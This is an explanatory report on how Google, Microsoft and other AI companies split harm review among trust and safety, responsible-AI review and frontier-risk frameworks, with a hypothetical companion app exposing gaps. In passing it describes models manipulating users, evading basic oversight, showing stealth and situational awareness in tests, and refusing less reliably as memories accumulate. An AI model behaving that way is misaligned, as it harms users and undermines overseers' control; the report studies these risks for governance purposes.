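# How AI companies divide responsible-AI review, trust and safety, and frontier-risk review

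## The three kinds of review and why they grew up separately

Several groups of employees at an AI company check its products for harm, both before and after release. Trust and safety teams write usage rules, detect abuse of live products and act against accounts or content. Responsible-AI reviewers assess a product, feature or use for harms to people, such as unfairness, privacy loss, psychological injury or violation of rights. A frontier-risk framework is a published company policy for testing the most capable models for abilities that could cause severe, large-scale harm, and for deciding what safeguards those models need. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic divide this work differently, and they do not all use these names for it.

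The general pattern looks like this, though individual companies depart from it.

| | Trust and safety | Responsible-AI review | Frontier-risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (the fact that starts a review) | A user report, an automated alert, a new form of abuse | A planned launch, or a use that meets a test for sensitivity | A new model, or a test result near a danger level |
| What staff examine | An account, a message, a pattern of conduct | A product, a feature, a use | A model |
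| Typical harms | Fraud, harassment, child sexual abuse material | Bias, lost privacy, psychological injury, violated rights | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI |
| Expertise | Policy, moderation, investigation, law | Human rights, social science, law, product engineering | Machine learning, security, biology and chemistry |
| Power to stop a release | Usually advice only; firm power over accounts | Can attach conditions to a use or refuse it | Written conditions for halting, in most frameworks |

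### Trust and safety

Trust and safety is the oldest of the three. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) uses internal and external company documents to trace its rise at the auction site eBay between 1995 and 2007. Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder, had hoped that buyers and sellers would police one another. His successor, Meg Whitman, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". The new department reconciled the two by presenting the company's control over users as protection of users, and other platforms later adopted its methods. Early trust and safety teams mostly fought fraud, spam, phishing and trolling, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. Social media then brought vastly more material to police. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest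 social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors on this work.

Law also shaped trust and safety. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded platforms from liability for what third parties posted, while leaving platforms free to moderate it. Companies set up many of their trust and safety teams partly to comply with laws from this period, and the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* gives this as a reason some teams still sit close to the legal department.

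Trust and safety staff do varied jobs and come from varied fields. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists policy writers, moderators, abuse investigators, engineers who build detection tools and people who answer requests from the police. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 current and former professionals, most of them in management or policy jobs. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and five computer science. Many interviewees said they felt heavily responsible but had limited say over the product, and that colleagues regarded them as a cost centre or as "blockers". The interviewers recruited at events and through acquaintances, so the study cannot show how often such teams are overruled. Another interview study,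 *Trust and Safety*, similarly found that staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do the job meaningfully.

AI companies inherited the trust and safety function largely intact. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes "platform safety teams" that define usage policies, monitor live products, take enforcement action and pass what they learn to the safety teams upstream. According to the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, an account of a podcast with Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, part of the job was to keep nudity out of the image generator DALL-E on the day it launched.

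On a marketplace or social network, users write the harmful messages, and the company can ban those users. When trust and safety work moved to chatbots, it also had to cover the company's own model, which writes half of the conversation. If the harm comes from that half, the company has no user to ban.

### Responsible-AI review

The second process came out of arguments about what companies should use AI for. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). In June Google published AI principles with seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy. It also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance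 that violates international norms. Google promised to assess "AI applications" and weigh their likely uses, including how close the technology was to a harmful purpose, how widely it would spread, and whether Google was selling a general tool or building something to order.

Microsoft went the same way at about the same time. It commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018 and wrote the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the review now runs. An employee answers a small set of factual questions about a planned product, and software routes the product to the requirements that fit it. A deeper "Sensitive Use" review begins if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

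- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities in a consequential way;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases for review before release, and the Sensitive Use team handled more than 450.

Reviewers of this kind can reject proposed uses. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it declined to build some applications, including real-time face recognition for a police department in California. This is the company's own account, though an unusually specific one. Refusing one use to one customer is also a much smaller step than holding back a model.

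The method suits a system with a known purpose, such as a tool that ranks patients for treatment. Microsoft observes that assessors of traditional machine learning looked mainly at a single model, its training data and a defined use. A general chatbot has no defined use, so reviewers have to guess which of its thousands of uses will matter.

### Frontier-risk frameworks

Frontier-risk frameworks are the newest of the three, and they were designed around the model. In September 2023 ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) expresses the hope that adopting one would be a reliable sign that a developer will recognise when it is too dangerous to keep building more capable models, and will react appropriately.

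Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the inspiration and modeled the policy on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) deliberately limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company acknowledged a wider spectrum of risks, and a year later it referred readers to its separate Usage Policy when discussing other risks in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

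Governments then spread the idea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including all four discussed here, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text, which commits each company to publish a framework for severe risks, define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep it below that level. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI.

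Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the company must review further or add safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff test a model before release, and often during training, and try to draw out everything it can do. The company promises stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model if it reaches the threshold.

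On paper, this process has the most power to stop a release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. At OpenAI, a board committee can delay a release. But these powers apply only to a short list of dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed harmful manipulation, although Microsoft described tracking it in early 2026. This is the use of a model's abilities to distort people's beliefs or behaviour, in some frameworks only at scale. A finding outside the list or below the threshold does not trigger these powers, however troubling it may be.

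The three processes probably grew up separately because each began as a response to a different complaint (from defrauded users, protesting employees, or researchers worried about catastrophe), and companies hired different people to deal with each one. Those people examined different things at different times. None of these histories includes a decision to keep the processes apart. By 2025 the split was visible in the terms used, with OpenAI discussing "frontier risk" in one chapter of its update and "non-frontier risks" in the next.

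### One product in three reviews

A hypothetical company has trained a new model and plans to use it to build a voice companion, an app that people talk to aloud and that remembers past conversations and adapts to each user.

The frontier testers get the model first, perhaps months before the app is named. They ask whether the model can guide a novice through producing a known pathogen, find and exploit software flaws on its own, or do the work of an AI researcher. If the company's framework covers harmful manipulation, they also ask how far the model can shift people's beliefs or choices in an experiment. If the model stays below every threshold, the frontier process gives no reason to hold it back. The testers have hardly considered voice and memory, since those belong to the app.

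Responsible-AI reviewers see the app shortly before launch. Under criteria like Microsoft's, the risk of psychological injury would be enough to trigger a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft has put a memory feature through one, and its newer Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. The reviewers ask whether the voice claims to have feelings, whether users can see and erase what the app has stored about them, and what happens when someone mentions suicide or the user turns out to be fourteen. They require some changes and approve the launch.

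The trust-and-safety team writes the rules for users, which forbid sexual role-play involving minors and using the companion's voice to impersonate or defraud anyone. The team builds detectors for both kinds of violation and staffs a queue for complaints. It tries to identify who is misusing the companion and decides what to do about their accounts.

Nobody in this story asks whether a year of daily conversation with the companion has left ordinary users lonelier or more firmly attached to false beliefs than they would have been without it. The frontier testers examined the model before it had a year of memories, and they look for harms on a far larger scale than one person's loneliness. The responsible-AI reviewers may well have worried about dependence, but at launch they could only forecast it. Trust-and-safety staff have the year of conversations, but they search them for misconduct,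 and these users have broken no rules.

A company could assign the question to someone, but it would have to do so deliberately, because the ordinary duties of the three groups do not include it. Microsoft, for example, describes monitoring after release and, since 2025, an Emerging Technologies programme for risks that formal policy may not yet address.

### Three kinds of gap

From here on, a gap means a hazard that no process examines, or that one process identifies but lacks the duty or authority to act on. The companion's effect on users after a year is a gap of the first and simplest kind.

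In a variation of this story, trust-and-safety analysts do notice, from relatives' complaints, that some users talk to the companion for eight hours a day and have stopped seeing friends. The analysts can suspend those accounts, but that would punish the people they want to protect. They have no authority to retrain the model or withdraw the memory feature, and the product's managers decline to do either.

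Or suppose the responsible-AI reviewers find, while testing the app, that the model refuses dangerous requests less reliably as it accumulates friendly memories of a user. They have the memory feature changed, record the problem in the app's file and approve the launch. No one tells the frontier team, which had relied on those refusals when it judged the model's safeguards sufficient. The company then releases the same model in another product with a different memory feature, even though some of its employees know about the problem.

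The three gaps need different remedies. If no process looks for a hazard, someone needs to own it. If analysts can see a hazard but not stop it, they need authority or a route to somebody who has it. If a finding stays in one team's files, that team needs a duty to report it. A shared committee may be enough to create that duty, but it would not ensure that anyone asks about lonely users. OpenAI's arrangement for feeding lessons upstream also addresses lost findings, and would not by itself give anyone the power to block. All three gaps look much the same to an outsider, who sees only that a product hurt people and the company did not prevent it. Telling them apart requires knowing who looked for the hazard, who knew about it and who could decide what to do.

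### What outsiders can learn

Each kind of public evidence supplies only part of that knowledge. Company documents set out who should review what, and on what conditions, but cannot prove that anyone followed the procedure. Independent checks are scarce. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports little evidence that assurance yet extends to company-wide governance or to compliance with frontier frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the highest score for a commitment to independent internal audit was Microsoft's 50%. Incident reports, especially those that draw on court filings or leaked messages, can reveal who knew of a danger and who overruled whom, but only in cases that went wrong and came to light. Laws and official codes establish what a company must do and which authority may ask about it. For example,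 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, but this doesn't establish how well they do it. Outside studies can find things that no company would publish, such as colleagues calling a safety team "blockers". But Shulruff and Menking gave their interviewees pseudonyms and asked no one to breach a confidentiality agreement, so readers cannot trace a complaint to a particular firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety claims through deep, secure access to non-public information.

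## Google's documents: separate reviews for models and for products

Google reviews its AI models separately from the products that use them. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a yearly publication on responsible AI, shows this split most clearly. Launch Review, a forum inside the company's laboratory Google DeepMind, approves the release of models. Applications that run on those models go through a different system, which consists of launch software, central reviews by risk experts, and further forums for particular kinds of application.

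Ten months earlier, Google had described its governance differently. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) described two councils at Google DeepMind and did not mention a launch forum. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.) Together, the two accounts cover five bodies.

| Body | Who sits on it, where Google says | What it does | Account |
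|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior responsibility manager | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles; advises teams | April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads it | Analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures | April 2025 |
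| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| Central expert reviews and application forums | Not stated | Review launches of applications | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | February 2026 |

The first pair of councils probably still exists, although the governance passage of the progress report names neither. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that was still online in September 2026, describes both in the present tense. The page could be out of date, but it was probably revised after April 2025, because it gives King's title as vice president and she was a senior director then.

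The AGI Futures Council and the AGI Safety Council also appear to be separate bodies. A scientist inside the laboratory leads the safety council, while the futures council brings together executives and members of Alphabet's board to discuss scientific "moonshots" and spreading AI's benefits as well as safety. Google most likely has one structure and described different parts of it on the two occasions. Some bodies advise on research and distant dangers, and others handle upcoming launches. Google does not explain how advice from the first group reaches the second.

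### How a model passes through the Frontier Safety Framework

Google's main written procedure for reviewing models is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024. The current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), has five steps.

Staff begin by identifying risks in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and models that accelerate AI research or escape human control. For each area, they write scenarios that end in severe harm and work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause them. Google calls this capability threshold a Critical Capability Level. One such level is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that researches better AI, at roughly the same cost. The scenarios involve a good deal of guesswork. For Gemini 3 Pro, a model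 from November 2025, Google DeepMind based its weapons scenarios on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

Staff measure the model against these levels before its first release outside the company. They give it tools and extra computing power so that the tests reflect what a system built on the model could do, as well as what the model can do alone. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches it might cross the critical level before the next full assessment.

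The third step is mitigation. Security measures make the model harder to steal or tamper with. Deployment measures limit what people can do with it. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse, verifying users' identities and acting against accounts. Much of this is ordinary trust-and-safety work, so the frontier-risk case for releasing a model can depend partly on how well trust-and-safety staff do it.

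Staff then test whether the safeguards hold and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the danger has fallen to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function" must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk before the company can release such a model externally. For misuse risks, the company can keep using the model internally without this decision, but for research automation and loss of control, high-risk internal deployment also requires it.

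When Google decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may count in the model's favour that a competitor already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, because Google's own release would then add little danger. This reasoning holds for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable under the framework. Google handles risks outside the four areas through what it calls its AI responsibility and safety practices, but the framework does not describe how those work.

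### Manipulation, and a lower set of thresholds

Harmful manipulation is the frontier hazard closest to the concerns of responsible-AI review. Google added it in September 2025, while OpenAI had made the opposite choice on persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the new threshold as a way to apply the company's research on manipulation by generative AI. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines the threshold, and version 3.1 keeps the definition. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably lead to more harm, on a severe scale, than would occur in a world without generative AI.

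Google calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It does not recommend costly security for a model that reaches this level, reasoning that the harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself.

The definition leaves a lot out because Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. This covers a propagandist who uses a chatbot to change the behaviour of a whole population, but not a voice companion whose users grow lonelier over a year, because nobody is misusing it. Modest harm to millions of people might add up to severe harm, but without a threat actor it would still fall outside the definition. Version 3.0 therefore moved extreme, deliberate manipulation into the frontier process but did not move ordinary dependence on a chatbot.

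The Tracked Capability Levels of April 2026 looked like a chance to go further. Google introduced them to catch less extreme risks sooner. They sit below the critical levels and apply to harm that is "significant but not severe". A model that reaches one must go through the same kind of mitigation and risk acceptance in proportion to the lower stakes, without a full safety case. Google has set two:

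- The first covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a significant attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The second covers models that understand their own situation well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

The second is worded much like a level that Google offered in version 3.0 only as an illustration, with no criteria for accepting the risk. Since April, a model that reaches it must undergo periodic assessments, which is a substantially stricter requirement. These assessments also cover high-risk use inside the company, which a launch review could easily miss.

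But Google has no tracked level for manipulation or cyberattacks. It lowered the threshold in two areas that already belonged to the frontier process, but not in manipulation, the one area that borders on responsible-AI review. Google says it may add levels for other risks. A tracked level for manipulation could bring smaller-scale harm into the frontier process, but the companion would still not be covered unless Google also dropped the requirement of misuse.

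*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the tracked levels good practice but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice and defines the stealth level vaguely. Both objections matter for the boundary with other reviews, because outsiders cannot tell which hazards Google has left to the product reviewers if they cannot tell where significant harm begins.

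### Gemini 3 Pro in two documents

Google's documents about its model releases reflect this division. Google DeepMind's model cards, the short public descriptions that accompany its models, summarise frontier results that it publishes in full in separate safety reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has two sections headed "Ethics and Content Safety" and "Frontier Safety", which cover different hazards and use different tests and standards of success.

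For the ethics section, Google ran automated tests throughout training, and specialists from outside the development team tried to provoke the model into breaking its content rules. Staff also conducted ethics and safety reviews before release. For the frontier section, Google tested the model against the September 2025 thresholds. Google divides the hazards among the documents as follows.

| Hazard | Where Google reports it | Published result |
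|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Model card, ethics section | Met the required launch thresholds |
| Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content such as promoting suicide, medical advice against the consensus | Model card, ethics section | Similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in human testing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Frontier report, with a summary in the card | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but below the critical level |
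| Cyberattacks | Frontier report, with a summary in the card | Alert threshold met, critical level not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Frontier report, with a summary in the card | More effective than a baseline without generative AI, but no alert |
| Automation of AI research | Frontier report, with a summary in the card | Well below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) | Frontier report, with a summary in the card | Solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth |
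| Worse behaviour in long conversations | Model card, ethics section, as one of two main risks | No figure |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Progress report | An improvement, with no figure |

Child safety is the only content hazard for which the card mentions a launch threshold. For the others, Google mostly compares the new model with the old one. In the automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro's handling of written prompts improved by 10.4 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its scores worsened by 0.2 points in other languages and 3.1 points on images. Google's staff checked the losses by hand and judged that almost all were false alarms or not egregious. Such a comparison can detect a decline, but it can't show whether the earlier model was good enough. The frontier tests instead start from a fixed description of dangerous ability, which outsiders can dispute.

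In cyber testing, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older set but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The model met the alert threshold, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level and released it. This is consistent with Google's written procedure, under which an alert calls for closer analysis and a response plan but does not by itself stop a launch.

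The manipulation result shows the gap between the processes more clearly. Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than the baseline without generative AI. But it showed no significant gain over earlier models and triggered no alert, so the frontier process gave Google no reason to hold it back. A reviewer of a companion app or a shopping assistant would still want to know about the result, because such a product could influence its users even without a threat actor. Google DeepMind (2026) connects its manipulation research to the frontier threshold and to the tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The same research could easily be connected to product reviews, but Google's public documents describe no duty to do so.

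Long conversations raise a similar problem. Google names possible deterioration over many turns as one of the model's two main risks, but the card contains no measurement of it. The progress report, published three months later, says the Novel AI Testing team had built a way to test personalised products at scale. Google was still developing the ability to test how agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) perform in long exchanges that draw on personal data. It had not published a standard for this risk that products must meet.

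Google has not always published its model cards on time. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite its public promises to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was on its way. The company may well have tested it, but until the card appeared, outsiders had only the spokesperson's word. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the cards with their dates, suggests that Google has since become more punctual. It dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the month of the model's release.

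### Gemini 4 Argon and a staged release

Google initially restricted access to its next major release. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, available only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it from hackers. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, thirteen days later. Though brief, the restriction is the most concrete sign in these documents that concern about a severe risk can change who gets a model and when. Google's published account of its product reviews includes no comparable case.

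Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers more than capability tests. Alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, it has sections on monitoring after launch, action against accounts and a trusted-access programme, so trust-and-safety work appears in the same document as the frontier assessment. The assessment of the manipulation threshold runs to about eleven pages, more than those for weapons and cyberattacks combined. Yet the chapter on misuse safeguards, which covers how completely they work and how well they resist attack, has headings for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation. Google evidently puts serious effort into measuring manipulation but has less to show on preventing it.

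### Owners, triggers, blocking power and handovers

Google clearly assigns responsibility for severe dangers in the four frontier areas to Google DeepMind. It is less clear who is responsible for other risks, partly because Google does not separate trust and safety from responsible-AI review as neatly as the general scheme suggests. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, wrote the foreword to the 2026 progress report, which covers everything from research to enforcement. Google's content adversarial red team, whose members attack models and products to find weaknesses, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The report also lists relationships and the mental wellbeing of AI users among the company's research priorities, but Google names no team that must decide what to do if a popular product makes its users dependent on it.

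The two kinds of review also have different triggers. Google says it evaluates a wide range of risks before launching any model or product. It does a full frontier assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of a model, version 3.0 of the framework required a new assessment whenever the model gained meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires one only if staff also believe the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids repeated work on minor updates but gives staff more discretion not to test. If a product team adds a memory feature to an unchanged model, the change may not trigger a frontier assessment, leaving only the product review.

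Only the Launch Review forum has an explicit role in approving models. It may also be the "appropriate governance function" that must accept the remaining risk, but Google does not say so. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, had a section on governance and accountability. Version 3.0 had none, and version 3.1 restored a three-sentence section that names no body. The GovAI commentary criticizes that section for not explaining who can stop a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates and advises, but it is unclear how much weight its advice carries inside the company. For products, Google writes that experts confirm that launches meet its standards, but does not say who makes the final decision if they don't.

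Some information passes between the processes. Under version 3.1 of the framework, monitoring after release can lead staff to revise a frontier assessment, and the text specifically mentions incidents in the frontier risk areas. Any material change to a safety case must go back to the governance function. Google also says it uses what it learns from user feedback, usage logs and outside reports to improve models and products. There is less evidence of information passing from frontier testers to product reviewers. The framework does not require the testers to tell product reviewers about a troubling result that falls below a threshold.

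Individuals may partly fill that gap. King co-chairs the council that applies the AI principles and also co-wrote the announcement of the manipulation threshold, and Google says that the two DeepMind councils work closely together. Researchers at the laboratory have also treated safety and responsibility evaluation as a single field (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*). Such links can work very well, but they depend on the right person noticing a relevant result.

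External checks on Google's AI are also split between products and models. Google (2025) reported certifying its Gemini app, cloud service and office software under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. For Gemini 3, it had independent evaluators such as Apollo Research run tests and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. An auditor could approve how the app is managed, and a tester could approve the model's limits, without either seeing a finding in one team's files that was relevant to both.

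## Microsoft's documents: one standard with a frontier branch

Microsoft puts models and products under a single rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, whereas Google reviews them separately. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams recently helped rebuild the standard, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the result. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, at three layers: models, platform services (on which customers build their own AI) and applications. A new Deployer Chapter covers finished applications that Microsoft gets from other companies for its own staff or the public.

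Each layer in the Developer Chapter has core requirements, which everything at that layer must meet. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its abilities or uses call for extra assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, AI agents and sensitive interactions. A companion app that remembers its users and can book restaurants for them would have to meet the core requirements for applications plus the scenario requirements for agents and sensitive interactions.

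Microsoft can add a scenario without rewriting the Standard's core, which makes the Standard easier to keep up to date. The Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft's policy on severe risks, remains a separate document, but Microsoft wrote the Standard's requirements for models to lead teams to the same expectations. The written rules are therefore connected, but it is harder to tell whether the same people see the results, or whether a finding in one branch can stop a launch in another.

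### A rule for companions

The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, would apply to such a companion. It requires techniques to stop an AI system from behaving as though it were human, sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, and adds stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft says its consumer products also use classifiers (software that detects harmful content), prepared responses to suicidal thoughts, age limits and parental controls.

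This goes further than anything in Google's documents, and the policy applies even when nobody is misusing the product.

The policy is less developed on measurement. Microsoft has added tests of AI companionship to its internal platform, but it is still discussing with MLCommons, an engineering consortium, how to measure psychosocial harm and whether safeguards reduce it. It has also agreed to study emotional dependency with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The transparency report gives no level of dependence at which Microsoft would have to change or close a product. A team could follow every design rule and still release a companion that some people come to rely on for most of their social contact, and the policy as Microsoft describes it does not specify what would happen then.

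### How a launch finds its requirements

Before a launch, an employee answers factual questions about the product, and the answers determine its risk level and its list of requirements. Microsoft's report does not list the questions. One might be whether the product remembers users between sessions. An engineer can answer that correctly without training in ethics, and it is harder to fudge than a question about whether the product is dangerous. But a product with a hazard that no question covers will get the ordinary list of requirements. Microsoft has added quality control to the process that assigns risk levels and requirements, and its Emerging Technologies programme gives teams early guidance on new abilities such as memory and operating a computer.

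Some answers lead to a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft gives an example for each of its three criteria: a system that prioritises access to healthcare (life opportunities), a safety alert system in a factory (injury), and cameras in public spaces that could restrict people's right to assemble (human rights).

The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Microsoft presents these figures without saying how many launches the reviewers refused, delayed or changed, so they don't show how strict the review is.

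Under the Deployer Chapter, Microsoft also prohibits any application that falls under a "restricted use", without weighing its risks. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and updates them periodically.

The risk level also affects who does the testing. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, attacks the models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk. Developers generally test everything else themselves, and reviewers check their work in a launch readiness assessment. The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, while teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases in the year to June 2026. This suggests that most launches depend on the developers' own tests.

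### The frontier branch, step by step

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026, tracks five abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft added the last two in the revision, which it made partly in response to new laws in the EU, California and New York.

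The process starts with a simple screening test. Staff run the model on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Microsoft calls these leading indicators because it expects a model to become good at them before it becomes dangerous. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since easier ones would no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. Staff repeat the screening during and after the first stage of training, after later training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that.

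A model that shows frontier abilities goes on to a deeper assessment. Staff test it for the tracked abilities themselves and try to draw out its full strength, for example by giving it tools, running several copies together or training it further on the dangerous task. They may also take account of conditions outside the model, including how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and freely downloadable models. Experts outside the development team decide whether to bring in external testers. The model then gets a rating for each ability, before Microsoft adds any safeguards. The published thresholds are, in outline:

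| Rating | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates steps such as choosing targets, for a low-skilled attacker | Completes tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors |
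| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a person of medium skill with a known one | Gives meaningful help to a low- to medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Completes tasks worth several days of human work, or the vast majority of coding at expert level |
| Critical | Helps an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barrier for a low-skilled person with a known one | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert team attack hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

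A model rated low or medium returns to the ordinary responsible-AI programme, which can then allow its deployment. A model rated high or critical needs further review, tighter security and safeguards. Staff then rate it again, and the rating must fall to medium or lower. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

Staff then send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The officers make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities. That duty is sensible because weak testing is the easiest way to get a low rating. The framework does not name the officers,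 but they probably include Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who together lead the company's Responsible AI Council. It is also unclear whether the officers review models that rate low or medium from the start.

The return to the ordinary programme matters a great deal for hazards such as fraud. A model that helps an unskilled criminal pick phishing targets rates only medium, so the frontier branch does not block it. This division of labour is reasonable if the ordinary programme and the teams that police accounts handle phishing well. The framework helps them by requiring documentation of the model's limits, its prohibited uses, and remaining risks, such as bias, that depend on where a customer uses the model.

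### Two tracked risks without thresholds

The table omits loss of control and harmful manipulation because Microsoft has not set thresholds for them. The company says it is still researching how to test for both before deployment and what level of risk to accept. Yet the framework instructs staff to use thresholds to rate a model on every tracked ability, including these two.

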